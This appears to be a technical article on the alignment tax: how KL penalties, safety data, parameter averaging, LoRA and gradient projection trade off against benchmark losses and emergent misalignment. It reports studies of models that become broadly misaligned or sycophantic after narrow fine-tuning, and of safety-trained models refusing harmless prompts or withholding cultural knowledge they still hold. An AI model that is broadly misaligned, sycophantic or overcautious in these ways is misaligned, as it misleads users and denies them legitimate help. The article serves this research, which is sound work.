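| λ | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
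| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

On code, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and almost none of the narrow behaviour. Raising it to 0.1 halved the narrow behaviour but reduced broad misalignment little further, so the main comparison understates how well the penalty can work on code. On legal advice, no tested coefficient removed most of the broad misalignment while keeping most of the narrow behaviour. At 0.03 most of the broad misalignment remained, and at 0.1 most of the narrow behaviour was gone.

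A company offering fine-tuning would therefore have to choose λ separately for each customer's data, and to choose well it would need a test for the side effect it wants to prevent. It could test for emergent misalignment, which researchers know to look for, but not for side effects nobody has thought of.

### The cost on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also checked whether the defences interfere with ordinary learning. They invented an algebra task in which the operators change meaning, so that 4 + 2 is 8 if plus and times swap. They used a reading test in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

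| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary algebra | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 | 1 |
| Algebra with redefined operators (three levels) | 0–1 | 30.00–37.68 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Faroese question answering | 0.00 | 41.60 | 44.55 | 1 |
| School mathematics with GRPO | 66.33 | 90.66 | 87.66 | Mean of 3 |

With the penalty, the model scored exactly the same as the untrained model at all three levels, so it learned nothing about the redefined operators. On Faroese, the penalty seems to have helped slightly. The 3-point gain is larger than the variation across five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning (mean 40.68, standard deviation 0.71), but Kaczér and colleagues tabulate no repeats with the penalty.

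The penalty may have blocked the algebra task but not the Faroese one because the original model gave the right algebra answers a much lower probability. Its initial scores don't explain the difference, since it could do neither task before training. In the Faroese test, the answer is a phrase from a passage in the prompt, so the original model probably gave the right words some chance. In the algebra task, the model had to learn to prefer answers that are wrong in ordinary arithmetic. If the original model gave such an answer a probability of one in a million, always giving it would require a reverse KL of at least 13.8 nats.

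The 3-point drop in mathematics could be noise, because the runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 2.9 points and the test had only 100 problems. Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3% at a coefficient of 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is lower than before training. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments on news passages, a penalty also reduced how much the models learned.

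### Mixing in selected safety data

The safety-data method adds examples of good behaviour to the training set instead of changing the objective. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless requests and answers from a public dataset and looked for examples that an aligned model finds much easier to predict than misaligned models do. They scored each example as

(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + a small constant)

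An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. High-scoring examples should be the most informative, because a model that is becoming misaligned would predict them badly. The misaligned models were trained on the other datasets, to imitate a company that hasn't seen the customer's data. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made the models less coherent, so the researchers removed the refusals.

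With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model's narrow behaviour stayed at about its original level, as the first table shows, and so did its accuracy on the redefined algebra and Faroese tasks. For reinforcement learning, only randomly chosen safety examples were tested, and they didn't reduce accuracy in mathematics.

The comparison is closer in the 32-billion-parameter model. Adding 5% selected data led to less broad misalignment than the KL penalty on legal advice (4.01% against 5.83%) but more on the other three datasets, including medical advice (7.89% against 2.50%). Raising the share to 50% reduced broad misalignment to below 0.5% on all four datasets and kept the narrow behaviour, but increased the amount of training data by half.

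Other defences also had drawbacks. A penalty on changes in internal activations, instead of output probabilities, had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training shifts the model less in that direction, worked very well in SFT. In reinforcement learning, however, accuracy in mathematics fell to 38.33% at the same strength.

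### Applying the penalty to other prompts

A forward KL penalty on a set of prompts has the same effect as training on the reference model's own answers to them, because minimising forward KL amounts to maximising log-likelihood on the reference model's text. Kaczér and colleagues tried such training by mixing in the original model's answers to harmless requests. Broad misalignment fell below 5% on all four datasets, and the narrow behaviour remained. Their KL penalty may have blocked learning because they applied it to the examples the model was supposed to learn from, rather than because it used KL.

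In experiments on selective generalisation, which means learning a task without its unwanted side effects, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applied a KL penalty only to about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They varied the strength of this and other defences against misalignment, and plotted how well the model learned to give bad medical advice, the intended task, against how well it behaved on general questions. Every defence sacrificed some of one for the other, but the KL penalty gave a better trade-off than more elaborate methods. It also beat mixing the same examples into the training data, where giving them enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the task.

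This ranking is the reverse of Kaczér and colleagues', but the two comparisons had different setups. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the harmful examples and carefully selected their safety data. The Qwen3-8B experiments applied the penalty to separate examples and took the mixed-in answers from an existing dataset. Training on those answers teaches the model their wording, whereas the penalty keeps it close to its own way of answering.

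The choice of examples still matters. In a second experiment, the researchers taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which users proposed only correct answers. The model became sycophantic, agreeing with users who were wrong. On divisor problems, only examples of correcting users about divisors prevented this, while examples about capital cities didn't. The results varied a lot between runs, but they fit the earlier argument that keeping KL small preserves behaviour only on prompts like those where it is measured.

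The protection may also end when the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, which found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is the easier solution to learn because it needs smaller parameter changes and is more stable. A penalty can keep a model in the narrow solution, but later training pushes it back towards the general one. This matters most for models whose parameters are public, since their developers can't require anyone to keep the penalty.

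### Penalties in current training recipes

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, partly because it requires a second copy of the model to supply the reference probabilities, which takes extra computation and memory. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its reasoning models, says that models trained with GRPO diverge substantially with or without the penalty, so the extra computation isn't justified. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, couldn't fit both copies into the memory of their two processors. *iGRPO* (2026) tested several small coefficients for the penalty and chose zero to save computation.

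Other developers want the model to move further from its starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that removing the penalty made updates less restricted without causing instability or overoptimisation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early when a question is easy. The base model rarely does either, so a penalty would discourage the behaviour the training is meant to produce.

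Removing the penalty doesn't always improve the result. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it raised GRPO's average accuracy from 53.37% to 53.97% but lowered the accuracy of the paper's own method from 54.13% to 53.31%. Lambert describes a clearer trade-off in TMax, a 2026 recipe for models that operate a computer's command line. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it.

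*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by subject. In some areas, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none gave better results. The paper also corrects the k3 estimator, which gives the wrong gradient when used in the loss. If a sampled token's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its reference value, the gradient of k3 pushes it back up with a weight of 999. DeepSeek multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. If those two probabilities are equal, the weight becomes ln 1,000, or about 6.9. DeepSeek reports that the original version's large, noisy updates destabilised training, so some of the penalty's poor reputation may come from how developers implemented it.

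*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says its developers removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. But training on one goal after another can erode skills from earlier stages, so they added a final stage to recover them. In this stage, the model being trained (the student) answers prompts from the earlier stages, and the finished model from the relevant stage serves as the teacher. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of those it rates as less likely. The score for each token is ln(teacher probability/student probability), and its average over the student's answers is the negative of the reverse KL. The method therefore still limits divergence, but after the earlier stages instead of throughout them, and on prompts from the tasks the model might have forgotten. DeepSeek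 tries to avoid the same problem by training on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage.

Many recipes without a reference penalty still limit the divergence between the model being updated and the version that generated the current batch of text. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without such a penalty when rewards were sparse. Lambert argues that in long tasks with many tool calls, this short-term drift now causes more trouble than distance from the starting model. Limiting this drift stabilises training but, like Zhang and Ba's moving reference, doesn't keep the model close to its base.

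Most of these recipes teach skills with answers that software can check. Lambert considers rewards based on such checks much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, which makes a KL penalty less necessary. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when training aims to suppress unwanted behaviour, because the score then usually comes from an imperfect classifier or judge. *Euston* (2026) has features of both cases, because it trains away sycophancy in mathematics but uses a checkable reward for correctly labelling statements true or false. Its KL coefficient is only 0.001, and the paper says a separate test of general capability is essential because this leaves the model free to move away from the reference.

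## Losses on benchmarks after preference training and refusal training

The most direct way to measure an alignment tax is to give a model the same tests before and after training. Researchers who have done this report results ranging from small gains to the loss of half a model's reasoning score, sometimes for nearly the same change in behaviour. They mainly report test scores rather than KL divergences, so their results are only indirect evidence of how the two are related.

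### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also often requires counting or arithmetic. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence implies another. "With examples" means the prompt included solved cases.

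| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
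| RTE, with examples | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The models trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-3 on reading and translation, but about 10 points above it on RTE.

Some of the loss may come from a change in how the models answer. On DROP, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 without examples but slightly above it with them. Examples show the expected answer format, so the SFT model probably could still do the task but used the wrong format without them. Reinforcement learning lowered the DROP score even with examples.

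The last column shows the remedy that Ouyang and colleagues adopted. They added a third term to the objective:

average reward − β · KL(tuned‖reference) + γ · average log-probability of pretraining text

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting γ to 20 or more reversed the losses, and 27.8 worked well at every model size. People liked the models' answers about as much as before. The main drawback was that the extra text doubled the training time.

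"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also reports an attempt to fix the losses with a stronger KL penalty in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. The penalty was still useful for its original purpose, because people rated the models highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and gave poor ratings at both 0 and 2.

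The two terms probably had different effects because they cover different text. The KL penalty applied to answers to customers' prompts, so it did little to limit how the model changed on reading tests. The pretraining term acts like a forward KL penalty on text that covers a far wider range of subjects. As argued earlier, a small KL protects ability only on the kind of prompts where it is measured.

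### Gains in larger models

In 2022, the Anthropic researchers who found the square-root relation between reward and KL also tested their assistants on standard language benchmarks. Training on human feedback lowered the small models' scores, in some cases severely. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did, which the researchers called an alignment bonus.

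InstructGPT doesn't fit that pattern. On SQuAD with no examples in the prompt, the models trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 6.6 points below GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 points below at 6 billion and 20.6 points below at 175 billion. These results show that a large model can still lose a lot, but they don't settle how the tax depends on size, because the two teams used different training data and mostly different tests.

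The three InstructGPT models also scored within 4 points of one another on SQuAD, even though GPT-3's scores at those sizes spanned 12 points. A habit shared by all three, such as giving long answers where the test expects a short phrase, could limit them to about the same score. In that case, part of the largest model's apparent loss would be another change in answering style.

### Averaging the parameters before and after training

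In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared ways to undo such losses. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless. In each round they used best-of-32 sampling to collect one answer to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained the model on those answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

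The most effective remedy was to average the parameters of the models from before and after this training:

averaged parameter = (1 − α) · value before + α · value after

If a parameter was 0.50 before training and 0.70 after, α = 0.2 gives 0.54. Averaging requires no further training and no data from earlier training. Lin and colleagues compared it with stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, training only a small number of added parameters, and penalising changes in the output probabilities. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and test scores than nearly all of these methods, at almost every setting.

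A stronger KL penalty, tested with PPO at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging prevented much more for the same loss of reward. Mixing in pretraining text, which worked for InstructGPT, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small to cover every ability, since they mixed in at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data.

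When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest third of the network's layers, the resulting model beat the trained model on everything they measured. They attribute this to both kinds of task relying on similar low-level features, such as the meanings of words. They then developed a version that chooses a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO, this version raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to its own 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. These gains are small, and the comparison leaves out the model from before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the original loss they recovered.

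### Refusal training in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Training a model to do this often makes it more likely to answer harmful questions, so developers add refusal training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting losses on benchmarks in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned all the parameters of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies, going through the data five times.

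They compared two sets of replies. In DirectRefusal, every reply has the same few words of reasoning and a refusal. In SafeChain, the replies contain long chains of reasoning. The table gives results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. AIME and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by a classifier.

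| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Training on a thousand short refusals lowered scores on all three tests by more than reasoning training had raised them. Training on SafeChain lowered them much less, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. The AIME figures are the least reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.0 to 30.0 is a difference of three problems.

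The other two models lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain training, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain replies were close to what it would have written itself, as they came from another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This fits the evidence that training a model on text like its own causes less forgetting. But its harmfulness also fell less than s1.1-32B's, so it may have lost less because it changed less overall.

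Refusing harmful questions doesn't require any loss in mathematics. By the earlier formula for the smallest possible divergence, cutting harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% requires a reverse KL of at least 0.88 nats per harmful question, and no divergence on mathematics problems. The fall from 91.6 to 48.8 on MATH-500 is therefore a side effect of this way of training. One possible cause is that every DirectRefusal example contains only a few words of reasoning, which could teach the model to reason briefly about everything.

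### Low-rank updates on the same refusal data

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal data too, but restricted how training could change the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + (a/r) · B · A

Here W is the original matrix, a is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has only 10,000. A rank-1 correction can respond to only one pattern in the layer's input and push the output in only one direction.

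| | *Safety Tax* | *LoRA is All You Need* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal data | DirectRefusal and SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
| Models | Three with 32 billion parameters | Three with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters |
| Parameters trained | All | All, or a rank-1 correction |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 5 for all parameters, 10 for the correction |
| Reasoning after DirectRefusal | 15 to 23 points lower on GPQA | Lower after training all parameters, near the original with the correction |

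When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the parameters of their own models, reasoning again got worse, so the difference is probably due to the restriction on the update rather than the choice of models. With the rank-1 correction, the models became about as safe as after full fine-tuning and stayed close to their original level in mathematics, science and programming. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved across the tests.

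They base their explanation on earlier evidence that one or a few directions in a model's internal activations largely control whether it refuses. Full fine-tuning changed far more than that. In most layers, the stable rank of the change, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of it, was between about 40 and 100. Most of those changes were presumably unnecessary for refusing and could have interfered with reasoning. Ranks above 1 gave no better trade-off, and correcting only 16 of the middle layers worked nearly as well as correcting all 48.

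They also prove a version of this for linear regression, where a model that has learned one task trains on another. They assume that the two tasks depend on separate directions in the input, and that in the new task's data the old task's directions contain only slight noise. The best fit to the new data ignores those directions, so full fine-tuning erases the old task completely. LoRA has only r directions to use and spends them on the new task first. If r is larger than the new task needs, the excess starts to erase the old one, and the loss on the old task is at most about

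C · (excess rank / effective number of directions the old task uses)

where C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With one rank too many, the old task loses less than 1% of C if it uses 118.5 directions, but it could lose 83% if it uses 1.2. LoRA should therefore protect complex abilities, such as reasoning, better than simple ones. The theorem describes training that runs until nothing more can improve. When the noise is slight, erasing the old task takes a very long time, so five passes through 1,000 examples might stop well before that point.

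To test their prediction, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, to refuse. As they expected, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance on other language tasks. This model was also much smaller than the others, which may have contributed to the result.

Neither paper's main comparison includes a KL divergence, although these two methods would make a good test of the measure. Both train the model to give the same refusals to harmful questions, so their divergence on those questions could well be similar. If KL divergence explains the difference in benchmark losses, the fully fine-tuned model should have diverged much more on mathematics problems. Researchers could check this with two models that refuse equally often.

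### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Other methods leave all the parameters free to change but edit each training step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* computes a gradient for the safety data and reference gradients for small samples of text that represent abilities worth keeping. It then removes any component of the safety gradient that lies along the reference gradients. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the reference gradient is (1, 0), the training step is along (0, 4). For a small enough step, this leaves the loss on the reference samples unchanged.

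The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. StrongREJECT measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, IFEval measures how well it follows instructions, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Method | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
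| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With averaged parameters | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Gradient projection kept almost all of the safety gain and instruction-following ability, though the model lost more on MMLU than it did with ordinary training. The remaining loss was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where IFEval fell from 67.3 to 57.7 with gradient projection and to 43.3 with ordinary training. Mixing in general data and averaging both lost much of the safety gain in these experiments. LoRA did far worse than ordinary training on IFEval, which agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result for a model without reasoning training.

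The protection depends on the choice of reference samples. In experiments with DPO alone, SimpleQA fell from 3.3 to 1.9 when the researchers used only samples of helpful answers, but was 3.4 when they added samples about truthfulness. About 100 to 200 samples of each kind were enough. In the SFT stage, the method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for training with general data mixed in.

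With the same safety data, DPO alone lowered IFEval by 1 point in Qwen and by 26 in Llama. Llama also became much safer, with its StrongREJECT score rising by 41 points compared with 19 for Qwen. Someone comparing only the benchmark losses would not see that Llama's behaviour had changed more.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. A judge model rewards the reasoning model for assessing whether a request is safe, keeping harmful content out of its reasoning and answer, making the two consistent, and offering something useful when it refuses. The training data also include mathematics, programming and general knowledge problems. The method changes the safety gradient only when it points against the gradient for these problems, so safety updates that also help reasoning stay the same.

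These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1 is supervised fine-tuning on refusals that include reasoning, and the GRPO model was trained with only one reward, for safe responses.

| Method | Average on safety tests | Average on five ability tests | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 44.0 | 65.5 | 39.8 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 36.1 |
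| GRPO | 78.7 | 61.8 | 34.9 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 33.7 |

The average hardly fell with SAVeR², but the LiveCodeBench score dropped by 6 points, more than with either of the other methods. Sun and colleagues describe the method as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but their proof is more limited. It shows that, to a first approximation, the edited safety updates don't oppose the reasoning objective, and it puts an upper limit on the loss that can build up from the remaining error. It covers only the kinds of problems included in training.

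Much of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning problems in the training data rather than from editing the gradient. Removing the gradient editing lowered the score on MATH-500 from 93.1 to 90.6 and on LiveCodeBench from 33.7 to 32.5. Removing the reasoning problems instead lowered the MATH-500 score by the same amount and the LiveCodeBench score further, to 30.1.

SFT on STAR-1 and on-policy training with GRPO each lowered benchmark scores by roughly 4 points. In *Safety Tax*, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered scores far more. The models and tests differ, but these results suggest that including reasoning in the refusals matters a great deal, perhaps more than whether the training is on-policy.

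Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score for recognising danger in its own reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Refusing to use an ability

Tests of mathematics and programming don't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless prompts to its training data cut this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. A refusal helps the user no more than an inability to do the task, but it is probably easier to reverse.

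On most benchmarks the two look the same, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, separated them using opinion surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models to predict how people in each country had answered, and scored each prediction as

1 − |prediction − survey average| / range of the scale

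If the average is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model predicts 4, the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The researchers singled out 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as gay rights and domestic violence. The table below shows the results for the open model OLMo-32B on these questions. The last column is calculated from the other two, counting every refusal as zero.

| Stage of training | Refusals | Score on the answers given | Score if refusals count as zero |
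| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

From the first stage to the last, refusals nearly quadrupled while the answers became slightly more accurate. On an ordinary benchmark, this would have appeared as a loss of about a fifth.

The model might have scored well on the questions it answered because it refused those it would have got wrong. To check, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the models gave to the survey's answer options at the moment they refused. Across all the models, predictions based on these probabilities scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for freely given answers, so the models seem to have kept the knowledge. In another experiment, strengthening an internal direction associated with refusal raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and removing the direction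 made the models answer.

This evidence covers a narrow set of questions. When the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores between refused and answered questions disappeared. The probabilities for a single question also shift when the answer options are relabelled, so only the averages are informative. The results may not apply to skills such as solving mathematics problems, which is very different from knowing what people in Jordan think about divorce.

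KL divergence doesn't distinguish refusal from lost ability either. If a model's refusal rate rises from 9.3% to 35.7% and nothing else about its answers changes, the reverse KL is 0.26 nats per question. A model that forgot some of the answers could have the same divergence.

The scores in *Safety Tax* also don't show why s1.1-32B did worse at mathematics after training on DirectRefusal. It could have been refusing problems, cutting its reasoning short or making more mistakes. Huang and colleagues give one example of a mistake, from the version trained on SafeChain. When asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f", it didn't refuse, but it no longer found the word that the original model had given. Counting the refusals among the wrong answers on MATH-500 would show how much of the loss they explain. Giving the model the first few lines of a solution and letting it continue would help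 to show whether it can still reason at length.
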